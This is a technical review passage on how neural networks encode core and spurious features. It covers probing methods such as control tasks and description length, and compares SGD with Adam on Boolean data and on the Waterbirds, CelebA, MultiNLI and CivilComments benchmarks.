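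The head only partly explains which features a network relies on. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify images by texture, while people go by shape. Kirichenko and colleagues report that a standard network classified by shape 21.4% of the time on images where the two conflict. Refitting its head on images with the usual textures removed raised this to 34.0%, and training the whole network on such images gave 81.4%.

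### Spurious features that stay in the embedding

A network may also stop using the spurious feature but still encode it. Qiu and colleagues tracked this over time in networks with one hidden layer of 100 neurons, trained with SGD on a constant supply of new Boolean strings. In the parity experiments, the networks learned the simpler spurious feature first. Even at λ = 0.99, they eventually fitted the core feature perfectly, so C was 1 and S was 0.

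At high agreement rates (λ), the decoded spurious correlation stayed high long after the networks had learned the core feature, even with a penalty on the weights, but at about λ = 0.6 it fell as the core feature emerged.

To explain why training leaves the spurious feature in place, Qiu and colleagues look at the loss of an idealised network with the score

h(x) = γ_c f_c(x) + γ_s f_s(x),

where γ_c and γ_s are the strengths of the core and spurious parts. When the features agree, the two parts add up in favour of the correct label. When they conflict, the spurious part counts against it. With σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), the average loss is

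L = −λ log σ(γ_c + γ_s) − (1 − λ) log σ(γ_c − γ_s).

Before the network has learned the core feature, γ_c = 0 and the loss is lowest at γ_s = log(λ/(1 − λ)). This value of γ_s is 2.20 at λ = 0.9 and 0.41 at λ = 0.6.

Next, suppose the network has learned the core feature to some finite strength and has dropped the spurious one completely. The slope of the loss at γ_s = 0 is

−(2λ − 1)(1 − σ(γ_c)).

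This slope is negative whenever λ is above 0.5, so the network could still lower its loss by using the spurious feature again. The spurious feature makes the score more confident on the majority examples, and on the training data this gain outweighs the loss of confidence on the minority. The slope is also proportional to 1 − σ(γ_c), which becomes tiny once the core part is strong, so training then changes γ_s very slowly.

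Qiu and colleagues' formula implies that the best γ_s never goes to 0, however well the network learns the core feature. As γ_c grows without limit, the best γ_s approaches half of log(λ/(1 − λ)), which is 1.10 at λ = 0.9 and 0.20 at λ = 0.6. Qiu and colleagues draw a weaker conclusion, writing that the best γ_s goes to 0 in this limit but that real training never gets that far.

None of this has to affect the predictions. Once γ_c is larger than γ_s, the idealised network's predictions match the core feature on every example. At λ = 0.9, with γ_s at its best value throughout, this happens once γ_c passes about 1.42. C then jumps from 0 to 1 and S drops from 1 to 0, while DSC stays at 1.

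The argument explains why γ_s stays large at high λ and becomes small at low λ, but not why the feature becomes hard to decode near λ = 0.6. A weak signal alone wouldn't cause this, because a decoder can amplify it. Perhaps the shrinking weights become too small to stand out from the rest of the embedding.

Results on natural images are also less clear. Izmailov and colleagues decoded the spurious feature before and after training on the target data. Gender became harder to decode in many of their CelebA networks, but there was no consistent trend on Waterbirds or the satellite images.

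### Core neurons and spurious neurons

The idealised score assumes that separate parts of the network compute the two features. This was largely true in the Boolean experiments. Qiu and colleagues sorted the hidden neurons by whether their largest weights late in training were on core or spurious coordinates. Nearly all the spurious neurons kept their largest weights on the spurious coordinates throughout training. The core neurons had not learned the spurious feature early on, and their weights on the core coordinates grew slowly.

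Pixels don't come with such labels, so for images the researchers fitted one new head to the core feature and another to the spurious feature. They then counted how many numbers in the embedding each head gave a sizeable weight. They call these numbers neurons too. They also set the weights of the neurons shared by both heads to zero and measured the decoded scores again.

| | Core neurons | Spurious neurons | Shared | DCC before and after removal | DSC before and after removal |
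|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 135 | 72 | 6 | 0.834, 0.779 | 0.826, 0.816 |
| Dominoes | 86 | 81 | 5 | 0.804, 0.800 | 1, 1 |
| CelebA | 149 | 134 | 12 | 0.814, 0.792 | 0.578, 0.542 |

The small overlap is about what chance would produce, though Qiu and colleagues take it as a sign of two separate subnetworks. Random sets of 135 and 72 neurons, drawn from the 2,048 in a ResNet-50 embedding, would share about 5. For CelebA the expected number is about 10. Removing the shared neurons did little damage. The counts rule out heavy sharing, but they don't show that training separates the two features in image networks; the evidence for that comes from the Boolean data.

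If the core and spurious features are encoded in different neurons, a new head can drop the spurious one just by shrinking the weights on its neurons. The researchers checked this on Boolean data by comparing the average size of the head's weights on core and spurious neurons before and after a refit.

| Head | Parity: core | Parity: spurious | Parity: ratio | Staircase: core | Staircase: spurious | Staircase: ratio |
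|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.53 | 0.97 | 1.58 | 1.38 | 0.77 | 1.79 |
| Refitted on data with the training λ | 0.57 | 0.16 | 3.56 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 2.13 |
| Refitted on balanced data | 0.57 | 0.01 | 57 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 17 |

In the parity case, refitting on balanced data raised the ratio from 1.58 to 57. The increase is clear, but the true ratio could be anywhere from about 40 to over 100 because 0.01 is a rounded number. The hidden layer was the same in all three rows, so the spurious neurons still carried their feature, but the last head barely used them.

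Refitting the head helped most early in training. This fits the idealised network, where the core part is present early on but weaker than the spurious part. The original head therefore gets the minority examples wrong, but a refitted head can get them right.

### When the core feature is missing from the embedding

In nearly all of these experiments, the core feature predicted the training labels perfectly. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, studied what happens when it doesn't, for example because people have mislabelled some images. They define core noise as the share of training examples in which the core feature and the recorded label differ, and spurious noise as the same share for the spurious feature. The usual Waterbirds data have 0% core noise and 5% spurious noise.

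Their theory uses a linear network with two layers, and noise with variance η_core² on the core feature and η_spu² on the spurious one. The lowest training loss comes from combining the two features, with a share

α = η_spu² / (η_core² + η_spu²)

of the weight on the core feature. If the spurious feature has four times the noise variance of the core feature, α is 0.8. If it is the other way round, α is 0.2.

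In the simplest case, the embedding is a single number that mixes the features in these proportions. A new head can only rescale that number. With α = 0.2, it would have to multiply the number by five to restore the core feature to full strength, which would also magnify the spurious part, now pure noise. For larger networks, Ye and colleagues prove that the error after a refit approaches at most 1 + η_core²/η_spu² times the lowest possible error if the core feature is less noisy than the spurious one. If the core feature is noisier, the error can be many times the lowest possible.

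They then tested this on networks pretrained on ImageNet. They flipped some of the labels, trained the networks, refitted the heads and measured accuracy on correctly labelled test images. For comparison, they refitted heads on the pretrained embedding without further training. On Dominoes they tried 25 combinations of core and spurious noise, each from 0% to 20%. Training raised the refitted accuracy by up to 6.7 points when the core feature was less noisy than the spurious one, and lowered it by up to 12 points when the core feature was noisier.

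On Waterbirds, with spurious noise fixed at 5%, training raised the refitted worst-group accuracy by 1.8 points when there was no core noise. Training lowered that accuracy when core noise was 6%, and lowered it by 5.5 points when core noise was 10%. The decline was smaller on CelebA, where the benefit of training shrank from 2.5 points to 0.5.

Training had made the core feature harder to read out, and the noisy labels used to fit the new heads don't explain the damage. At 10% core noise on Waterbirds, a head fitted to the main directions of variation in the pretrained embedding got 93.1% on the worst group, while the fully trained network, whose head learned from the same noisy labels, got 87.6%. A decoder would therefore have correctly given the trained network the lower score.

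A network can also lack the core feature when the labels are clean. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analyse strings of d coordinates, each +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two coordinates differ (exclusive-or, XOR), and the spurious feature is the third coordinate. They train both layers of a small network with SGD.

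Earlier work had shown that such a network learns the XOR from slightly more than d examples if there is no spurious feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that with a strong enough spurious feature, this much training isn't sufficient. As d grows, majority accuracy goes to 1 and minority accuracy to 0, so C goes to 0 and S to 1. The proof follows the weights through three stages:

1. In a very short first stage, each neuron's weight on the spurious coordinate takes the same sign as that neuron's weight in the head.
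2. The spurious weights then grow exponentially. The XOR weights can grow at a similar rate, but the push that gets them started is smaller by a factor of about √d.
3. Once the spurious weights are large, the network is confidently right on the majority examples, so those examples hardly contribute to the gradient. The XOR weights almost stop growing.

Here the hidden layer itself has barely learned the XOR, so the head isn't ignoring a well-encoded feature. But the theorem is about the network's own predictions. If the hidden layer is very wide, a new head might still recover some of the XOR from neurons that are close to random.

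The theorem also requires the minority share, 1 − λ, to shrink towards zero faster than 1/log d as d grows. For a fixed minority share, LaBonte and Muthukumar have simulations and a simplified calculation but no full proof. In simulations with 100 coordinates and a large enough minority share, the spurious weights first grew and then shrank, and several neurons learned the XOR after about 500 steps. The networks split into XOR neurons and spurious neurons and never fully lost the spurious feature, much as Qiu and colleagues had found with parities.

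The simplified calculation follows a single neuron. The spurious part settles at a strength of log(λ/(1 − λ)), the same value as in the loss argument. The XOR weight then grows exponentially at the rate

2λ(1 − λ) log(λ/(1 − λ)),

which is about 0.40 at λ = 0.9 and 0.09 at λ = 0.99. If it starts at 0.01, it takes nearly five times as long to overtake the spurious weight at λ = 0.99 as at λ = 0.9. For any fixed λ below 1 it gets there eventually, so a low decoded core score may only mean that training stopped too soon.

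## What the decoder adds and what it cannot see

High decoded scores can mislead, just as low ones can, because they depend on the decoder and its data as much as on the network. Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) prefer to compare them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

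### Scores from untrained networks

A decoder can often recover a simple feature from an untrained network, because the network's layers mix the inputs and pass them on even when the weights are random. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, studied small networks with 32 inputs, each 0 or 1, where the simple feature was the value of a single input. A linear decoder recovered it from the last hidden layer of an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy, which is a decoded correlation of at least 0.96.

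The spurious feature in the Boolean experiment of Vasudeva and colleagues was also a single input, one coordinate out of 50. They report a DSC of 0.78 for SGD and 0.36 for Adam, but their main text gives no score for an untrained network. A rough calculation, which doesn't come from their paper, suggests how high it could be. Suppose the embedding is z = Ax, where A is a random matrix that turns the 50 coordinates into 20 numbers. These keep 20 of the 50 dimensions, so the best weighted sum of them recovers on average 20/50 = 40% of the variance of any one coordinate x₁. That sum has the form

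0.4 · x₁ + noise,

where the noise comes from the other 49 coordinates and has variance 0.4 − 0.4² = 0.24. If the noise is roughly normal, the sign of the sum matches x₁ with probability Φ(0.4/√0.24) ≈ 0.793, where Φ is the normal distribution function. The decoded correlation is then 2 × 0.793 − 1 ≈ 0.59.

The same calculation gives 0.38 for an embedding of 10 numbers and 0.95 for one of 40. Real layers are nonlinear, so these figures are only a guide, but they affect how to read the published scores. Relative to a baseline of 0.59, SGD made the spurious feature easier to decode and Adam made it harder, but both made it harder if the baseline is 0.95.

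The core score in that experiment also has a baseline above zero. The core staircase has degree 8 and, with ties counted as +1, equals +1 on 64% of random strings. A decoder that always answers +1 would therefore have a DCC of 0.27 on such strings, and SGD's 0.51 is only 0.24 higher.

A simple way to see what training contributed is to decode both features from the same network at its starting weights, using the same decoder and examples, and report those scores next to the trained ones. The difference alone isn't enough, because a feature that starts at 0.96 can gain at most 0.04. For a pretrained network, the starting weights are the pretrained ones, and Qiu and colleagues note that these often already give very high decoded core correlations.

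### Decoders that are too weak or too strong

Suppose an embedding holds two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, as separate numbers, and the core feature is their product. Logistic regression can't use either number to predict the feature, so the DCC is about 0. A decoder with a hidden layer could learn to multiply them and score 1. But it could do the same with the raw input, so we would learn nothing about the network from its score.

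A linear decoder is strong enough for the last layer if the question is what the head could use, since the head is also a weighted sum. It is too weak to show that a feature is absent altogether. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives homomorphic encryption as an extreme case. This method allows calculations on encrypted data without decrypting them, so a system could compute a feature while a simple decoder found no trace of it in the activations.

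Hewitt and Liang devised a test for decoders that are too strong. They fitted decoders to predict each word's part of speech from its embedding in ELMo, a language network. They also made a control task, in which every distinct word gets a random part of speech and keeps it wherever it appears. Because these labels are random, a decoder can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Their measure, selectivity, is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

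| Decoder | Real labels | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix limited to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The four decoders were almost equally accurate on the real labels, but the one with 1,000 hidden units could memorise nearly everything. It also often took "Systems" in a company name for a plural proper noun, perhaps because it combined signs of a plural with signs of a name. The linear decoder made this mistake less often. A smaller hidden layer, fewer training examples or a suitable penalty on the weights helped to limit the decoder on this task. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during fitting, didn't help, although it was the most popular method.

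On the harder task of finding which other word each word depends on, however, the most accurate decoder had two hidden layers, even after Hewitt and Liang had tuned all the decoders for selectivity. It reached 92.8%, against 91.0% for the bilinear decoder, the closest equivalent of a linear one. The network apparently encoded some information about sentence structure in a form that the simpler decoder couldn't use.

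A control task must assign its random labels to items that recur in the data, as words do. If every image in Dominoes got its own random label, no decoder could predict the labels of new images, and selectivity would add no information beyond the decoder's accuracy. In the Boolean data, one could instead give a random label to each of the 256 patterns of the eight core coordinates. A decoder that predicted those labels on new strings would be computing functions of the coordinates itself.

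Selectivity isn't always a reliable way to rank decoders, because it measures the decoder and the embedding together. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reads out a property by prompting the language model itself. This method reached 74.5% on a control task, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on the real task, which made it the least selective probe in the comparison. Other tests in the paper pointed the other way. The paper argues that high control accuracy needn't come from the probe alone, because the embedding may help the probe learn even random labels.

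### Counting the bits

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures how much effort a decoder needs to reach its accuracy. The description length is the number of bits that a sender who has the embeddings and the labels needs to transmit the labels to a receiver who has only the embeddings. If both have a decoder that gives the true label a probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and 0.15 bits at p = 0.9.

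The receiver doesn't have the decoder at first, so its cost has to count as well. In the simpler of two methods, the online code, the sender transmits a small first block of labels at the full price of log₂ K bits each, where K is the number of classes. Sender and receiver then fit the same decoder to that block and use it to encode the next one. They refit it to all the labels so far, and continue until the data run out:

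L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1),

where t₁ is the size of the first block and pᵢ is the decoder fitted to the first i blocks. A decoder that does well after a few examples gives a short code. The other method, the variational code, adds the bits needed to describe the decoder's weights to the bits needed for the labels. The two methods gave similar results.

A decoder with two hidden layers was more accurate on the control labels (96.3%) than on the real parts of speech (93.7%) when applied to ELMo's lowest layer, which represents each word without its context. The online code was 302 kilobits long for the control labels and 173 for the real ones. Voita and Titov repeated this comparison with ten decoder settings. Accuracy was higher on the control labels in eight of them, but the code was shorter for the real labels in all ten. Description length also separates trained networks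 from untrained ones more clearly than accuracy does. In another experiment, accuracy was 97.8% on ELMo's first contextual layer and 95.7% on a version with random weights above the word layer, while the code lengths were 192 and 294 kilobits.

For core and spurious features, one could compute the online code by refitting the usual logistic regression on growing subsets. The result would distinguish a feature that the decoder learns from 50 examples from one that takes 2,000, even if both end with the same decoded correlation. It wouldn't help if the decoder is too weak, because labels that a linear decoder can't predict still take about 1 bit each to encode.

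Researchers still use both checks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents control tasks as a baseline for probes, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses description-length probes.

### Faint features and the penalty on weights

A network can compute two features equally well and still represent one of them far more strongly. In their main experiment, Lampinen and colleagues trained a network to report two independent features through separate outputs. The simple feature was the value of one input, and the complex one was the parity of four others. The network learned both perfectly, but according to the 2025 paper, the simple feature explained over 50% of the variation in the last hidden layer, while the complex one explained about 5%.

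When the researchers kept only the two directions in which the activations varied most, the network still identified the simple feature perfectly. Its accuracy on the complex feature stayed at chance until they kept four directions.

The gap exists partly because networks learn simple features earlier. Training on the complex feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The other reason is that networks can compute a complex feature in more ways. A network can compute an exclusive-or as "either, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first", and the two leave different patterns in the activations. When the researchers trained the complex feature first and also counted every pattern of its four inputs, the gap disappeared.

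The bias towards simple features is common but has exceptions. In one set of image experiments, residual networks (the family that includes ResNet-50) represented shape more strongly than colour, although they learned colour faster. The optimiser can also affect the bias. Without dropout, the small networks favoured the simple feature by a large margin with every optimiser tested. With moderate dropout, networks trained to convergence with Adam slightly favoured the complex feature, while those trained with SGD still favoured the simple one.

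A decoded correlation measures how often the decoder predicts a feature correctly, so a feature that accounts for little of the embedding's variance can still score 1. But decoding such a feature may take large weights, and how strongly the ℓ2 penalty discourages them depends on the embedding's scale. If every number in the embedding is ten times as large, the decoder can make the same predictions with weights a tenth the size, which makes the penalty a hundred times smaller. The same default setting therefore penalizes two training methods differently if their embeddings differ in scale.

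A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Let the embedding consist of two numbers,

z₁ = f_c + 2f_s  and  z₂ = 0.01 f_s.

The weighted sum z₁ − 200z₂ equals f_c, so a perfect decoder exists. But with 2,000 balanced examples and scikit-learn's default penalty, the fitted decoder gives z₂ too little weight to cancel the spurious part of z₁. Its predictions follow f_s on every example, and the DCC is 0. Multiplying both z₁ and z₂ by ten leaves the information in the embedding unchanged but raises the DCC to 1.

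One can avoid the problem by rescaling each number in the embedding to a standard deviation of 1, as Kirichenko and colleagues did, and choosing the strength of the penalty separately for each network on balanced validation data. However, a number that hardly varies may be mostly noise, which rescaling amplifies.

Such extreme cases may be rare, since Qiu and colleagues gained little from tuning the penalty. That is good evidence for their own networks, but by default they used one optimiser per dataset (SGD on the Boolean data and Adam on Dominoes, for instance), so they had little opportunity to test whether the penalty affects two optimisers differently. Anyone comparing optimisers can check this by repeating the fit at several penalties and seeing whether the order changes.

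### Leftover association in the decoder's data

If the two features agree in 60% of the examples used to fit and score the decoder, an embedding that holds only the spurious feature gets a DCC of 0.2 when it should get 0. Scoring on balanced examples removes this error. But even if the scoring examples are balanced, a decoder fitted to unbalanced ones may give weight to the spurious feature when the core feature is available, and then make mistakes where the two conflict.

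The mistakes are likely to be worse when the spurious feature is simple. Lampinen and colleagues took networks that had learned both a simple and a complex feature and fitted new classifiers to their embeddings, using data in which the two features predicted the label equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mainly on the simple one. Linear and nonlinear classifiers gave similar results.

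Even careful balancing can leave a small association. In a random half of a balanced set of 532 Waterbirds images, the share in which bird and background agree typically differs from 50% by about two percentage points, a correlation of about 0.04. Drawing the same number of images from each group brings the correlation to zero, but balancing doesn't always separate the features. In MultiNLI, as Qiu and colleagues point out, removing a negation word can change the meaning of the sentence, so the spurious feature is partly a component of the core one.

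*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shows how to build a control task around a known shortcut. Its probes use a language model's hidden states during step-by-step reasoning to predict whether copying a state into another run will let the model recover the answer. States early in the reasoning succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. The researchers therefore shuffled the real labels among states at the same position and fitted control probes to the shuffled labels, with the same penalty as the real probes. The real probes beat these controls in all 50 cases at the layers the paper focuses on.

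The same idea would work for decoded core scores. Shuffling the core labels among examples that share a value of the spurious feature keeps any leftover association between the two features but removes every other link between the embedding and the core labels. If a decoder trained on the shuffled labels scores clearly above chance, the decoder's data are still unbalanced.

### The choice of layer

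DCC and DSC describe only the last embedding. This is the layer to examine before replacing the head, but a feature that is hard to decode there may be easy to decode earlier, and a comparison between networks can give different results at different depths. Lampinen and colleagues trained convolutional networks without residual connections to classify the colour, texture and shape of objects. Colour dominated the layer that pools information across the image, but was less dominant in the last hidden layer. In transformers trained on strings of nested brackets, nesting depth explained the most variance at the end of the encoder, the part that processes the input string. Just before the output, the type of the first bracket, which was the simplest feature, explained the most.

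Selectivity and description length, the two standard corrections for accuracy, can also rank the layers of one network differently. Hewitt and Liang's linear decoder found parts of speech slightly more accurately in ELMo's first contextual layer (97.2%) than in its second (96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). They suggest that the word itself is easier to identify from the first layer, which helps with both the real and the control labels. Voita and Titov used a decoder with two hidden layers and found that which layer had the higher accuracy depended on the decoder's random seed. Description length was consistently shorter for the first layer, with online codes of 96 kilobits against 115 for the second. The two corrections measure different things, because selectivity subtracts the decoder's success at recognising words and description length does not.

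One remedy is to fit a decoder at every layer and report the whole profile. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do this to compare optimisers in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*. They measure the margin, the gap between a decoder's score for the correct class and its scores for the others. Muon's margins were larger than Adam's and SGD's at nearly every layer, so the finding doesn't depend on one choice of layer. But their decoders predict the ordinary class labels and don't separate core features from spurious ones.

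### Spurious features that nobody has named

Computing a DSC requires a label for the spurious feature on every example, so a feature that nobody has thought of has no score. Such a feature can also inflate the DCC. If waterbird photographs tended to be sharper than landbird photographs, balancing the backgrounds would not remove that difference, and a decoder for the bird could use it.

Looking at individual images can help find such features. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan, 2024) trained a network to tell white squares, ovals and hearts apart. In about 60% of the training images, squares were on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right. A common way to find out what a network responds to is to look at the highest-scoring images. The six test images with the highest scores for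 "square" were all large squares, and their positions did not reveal the bias.

O'Mahony and colleagues then looked at six random images whose score for "square" was close to zero. Three showed other shapes on the left, where squares had usually been in training. The other three showed squares, two of which were not on the left. Even without group labels, a person could begin to suspect from such images that position matters. Six images are a very small sample, and the researchers already knew what they were looking for. Still, their approach can suggest a feature to label, and once someone has labelled it, the usual decoder can measure it.

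## Comparing optimisers by decoded scores

With labels for both features, one can change a single part of training and measure the effect on the decoded scores. Vasudeva and colleagues trained the same network on the same kind of Boolean strings with SGD and with Adam, and the Adam networks had higher core scores and lower spurious scores. A simpler dataset with only two useful inputs had given them reason to expect a difference.

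### A straight boundary and a bent one

Each example in the simpler dataset is a point (x₁, x₂), and the points form three clusters. The left cluster is labelled −1, and the upper-right and lower-right clusters are labelled +1. In one setting, the centres are (−0.375, 0), (0.225, 0.3) and (0.225, −0.3), and the points scatter around them with a standard deviation of 0.1.

The vertical line x₁ = 0 separates the classes fairly well, but the best boundary is close to

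2x₁ + |x₂| = 0,

which has a bend at the origin. The point (−0.05, 0.3) lies to the left of the vertical line but is closer to the upper right cluster than to the left one. The bent boundary gives it the label +1, and the straight one gives it −1.

The network has one hidden layer. Each hidden neuron has two weights, w, and outputs w · x if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The head's weights are fixed at +1 or −1, so training changes only the hidden weights. For a neuron with head weight +1, gradient descent moves w towards the average of y · x over the examples that activate the neuron.

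Suppose such a neuron points to the right and slightly upwards. It is active on most examples in both right-hand clusters. One cluster pulls its weights up and the other pulls them down, so the vertical pulls nearly cancel, leaving a small upward pull. Gradient descent takes steps in proportion to the gradient, so the vertical weight grows much more slowly than the horizontal one, and the neuron turns towards the horizontal.

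A sign-based update ignores the size of the gradient and moves every weight by the same amount η. Adam does this when its running averages keep no past gradients. The small upward surplus now produces a full step, so both weights grow equally and the neuron ends up pointing along the 45-degree diagonal.

Vasudeva and colleagues prove that this happens to the whole network. Under gradient descent, every neuron ends up horizontal and the network's score is proportional to x₁. Under the sign-based rule, the neurons with head weight +1 end up pointing along (1, 1) or (1, −1). Those with head weight −1 end up pointing along (−1, 0), because their vertical steps alternate between up and down. There are about two of these for every neuron that points diagonally upwards, so just to the left of the vertical line, with x₂ positive, the score is proportional to

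(x₁ + x₂) − 2(−x₁) = 3x₁ + x₂.

By symmetry, the boundary is 3x₁ + |x₂| = 0, which is bent slightly less than the best boundary. The paper also proves that this boundary gives a lower test error than the vertical line for a range of cluster positions and spreads.

The theorems assume unlimited data, a fixed head and a simplified loss. For Adam with long running averages, the paper's proof covers only clusters that are single points. In that case the upward surplus is zero for a neuron active on both right-hand points, so the sign-based rule loses much of its advantage. With the centres above, about 30% of the neurons end up using x₂ under Adam and 15% under gradient descent.

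In experiments with 5,000 examples and an ordinary loss, Adam still produced the more bent boundary, but its test accuracy was only 0.32 percentage points higher. Training in small batches also made Adam's boundary less bent.

Both inputs in this dataset, x₁ and x₂, carry real information about the label, so neither is spurious. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect Adam to use more features, but it doesn't explain why Adam would drop one, as it did in the Boolean experiment.

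### SGD and Adam on the Boolean data

Vasudeva and colleagues trained three-layer networks, 20 neurons wide, on their 50-coordinate strings (core degree 8, spurious degree 1, λ = 0.9). They trained each network for 80,000 passes through 10,000 strings and used five random seeds for each optimiser. They compared the networks at the lowest training loss that both optimisers reached, and also report the scores at the end of training.

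| | SGD, matched loss | Adam, matched loss | SGD, end | Adam, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 89.6% ± 1.9 | 97.9% ± 0.7 | 89.5% ± 1.9 | 99.2% ± 0.4 |
| DCC | 0.51 ± 0.08 | 0.87 ± 0.03 | 0.51 ± 0.06 | 0.95 ± 0.01 |
| DSC | 0.78 ± 0.08 | 0.36 ± 0.06 | 0.81 ± 0.10 | 0.20 ± 0.08 |

Networks trained with either optimiser learned the spurious feature early. With SGD, they gradually learned part of the core feature and kept the spurious one, whereas with Adam, the spurious feature soon became harder to decode as the core feature emerged. For both the core and spurious scores, the gap between optimisers had the same direction with other starting weights and with a core staircase of degree 9, though its size varied.

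### From decoded scores to a choice of optimiser

Vasudeva and colleagues conclude from these scores that SGD "relies heavily on the simple spurious feature". They don't recommend Adam for every task, but their results invite a practical argument for using it when a shift is likely:

1. The decoded scores differ between SGD and Adam.
2. The choice of optimiser causes the difference.
3. The difference means that the Adam networks rely less on the spurious feature.
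4. Adam should therefore do better when the association between the spurious feature and the label weakens or reverses.

The optimisers' scores differ by 0.36 for DCC and 0.42 for DSC, several times the stated errors. A high score for an untrained network can't explain these gaps, because both optimisers started from the same kind of random weights. A difference in the scale of the embeddings could affect the decoder's penalty, but that seems unlikely to produce gaps this large, since the decoder has only 20 numbers to weigh and thousands of strings available.

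The experiment compared the two optimisers on the same network and data distribution but at different learning rates, so it doesn't isolate the optimiser's effect on the decoded scores. Vasudeva and colleagues tried several rates for each optimiser and kept the "best performing" one, without defining the phrase. The best rate could differ depending on whether they judged it by training loss, test accuracy or DCC. Separating the effect of the optimiser from that of the learning rate would require the decoded scores at every rate tried. If Adam's scores at its worst rate were still better than SGD's at its best, the criterion wouldn't affect which optimiser did better.

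Comparing the networks at the same training loss addresses another possible explanation, that the Adam networks had got further in training. SGD's scores at the matched loss are almost the same as its final scores, while Adam's kept improving after that point. So SGD probably reached the matched loss late in its training, and Adam well before the end of its own, which if anything puts Adam at a disadvantage in the comparison.

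Networks with equal loss can use different features. At λ = 0.9, the idealised network from earlier, with score γ_c f_c(x) + γ_s f_s(x), can reach a loss of 0.325 using only the spurious feature, at a strength of 2.20, or only the core feature, at a strength of 0.96. Comparing optimisers at equal loss can therefore show which feature each one used.

Matching networks on training loss doesn't control for memorisation, which can also lower the loss. About 1,000 of the 10,000 training strings had conflicting features, and the SGD networks may have memorised some of these instead of learning the core rule. Their test accuracy was 89.6%, slightly below the 90% that reading the spurious coordinate alone would give on strings with the training mix. Training on fresh strings at every step, as Qiu and colleagues did, would largely remove the problem.

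The decoded scores alone don't establish that a network relies less on a feature, because they leave out the original head. Here, though, we can combine them with the test accuracies.

The test strings can't have been balanced, because an accuracy of 89.6% on balanced strings would mean an output core correlation of 0.79, far above SGD's DCC of 0.51. If the features agreed in 90% of the test strings, as in training, they conflicted in the other 10%. The Adam networks made errors on 2.1% of all test strings, so even if every error fell on strings with conflicting features, their accuracy on those strings was at least 79%.

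For SGD, the DCC supplies a ceiling. If no head could do better than 0.51, the accuracies on agreeing and conflicting strings add up to at most 1.51. Together with the overall accuracy of 89.6%, this gives

0.9(1.51 − b) + 0.1b ≥ 0.896,

so the accuracy b on conflicting strings was at most 58%. In terms of the output spurious correlation, S was at least 0.35 for SGD and at most 0.21 for Adam.

The fitted decoder may not have found the best possible head, but the best DCC would have to be about 0.69 for SGD to match Adam's minimum of 79%. So the Adam networks very probably relied less on the spurious feature. Computing C and S directly would have settled this without these steps.

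Adam should do better under shift on these strings, as long as only the agreement rate changes. We need separate evidence to extend that conclusion to other data, and Vasudeva and colleagues offer several tests. One used handwritten digits with a coloured patch of 2 × 2 pixels in the top left corner. The patch was red on every 0 and green on every 1 and 2, and the network had to separate the 0s from the other two digits. The researchers then swapped the colours in the test images.

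| | Accuracy with colours swapped | Agreement with a linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 66.6% | 95.5% |
| Adam | 86% | 84% |

The second column compares each network's predictions with those of a linear classifier trained on the same task. SGD's predictions were closer to the linear classifier's, as the theory suggests. Adam clearly did better than SGD after the swap. SGD's accuracy was also poor in absolute terms, since a network that labelled every image "1 or 2" would be right about two thirds of the time.

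Adam also had higher decoded worst-group accuracy on Dominoes. For natural data, the main evidence is a comparison on the four standard benchmarks.

### Worst-group accuracy on four benchmarks

These results come from the networks' original heads and are averages over four runs. The average accuracy gives every group the same weight.

| | Worst group, SGD | Worst group, Adam | Average, SGD | Average, Adam |
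|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 71.95% ± 0.94 | 73.44% ± 2.57 | 85.74% ± 0.34 | 86.33% ± 1.09 |
| CelebA | 67.64% ± 3.09 | 68.19% ± 2.66 | 93.73% ± 0.32 | 94.10% ± 1.11 |
| MultiNLI | 54.38% ± 1.59 | 67.21% ± 1.93 | 80.17% ± 0.78 | 81.78% ± 0.16 |
| CivilComments | 43.72% ± 4.22 | 69.64% ± 2.18 | 72.99% ± 1.68 | 83.71% ± 0.98 |

Vasudeva and colleagues describe Adam's worst-group accuracy as significantly better across these datasets. That is fair for the two text datasets, where the gaps are 13 and 26 points, but the image results are compatible with no difference. The gap on Waterbirds is 1.5 points, less than Adam's stated error, and the gap on CelebA is half a point, with errors of about 3 points for each optimiser.

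The tuning was also uneven. For the image datasets, the researchers took a single SGD setting from earlier work but tried two learning rates and two strengths of weight decay for Adam. For the text datasets, they tried two learning rates for Adam and only one for SGD, though they also varied SGD's momentum, which carries part of each update into the next. They chose models by worst-group accuracy on the validation set, so each extra setting was another chance to raise the reported number. Adam still gained very little on the image datasets, even though the researchers tried more settings for it there.

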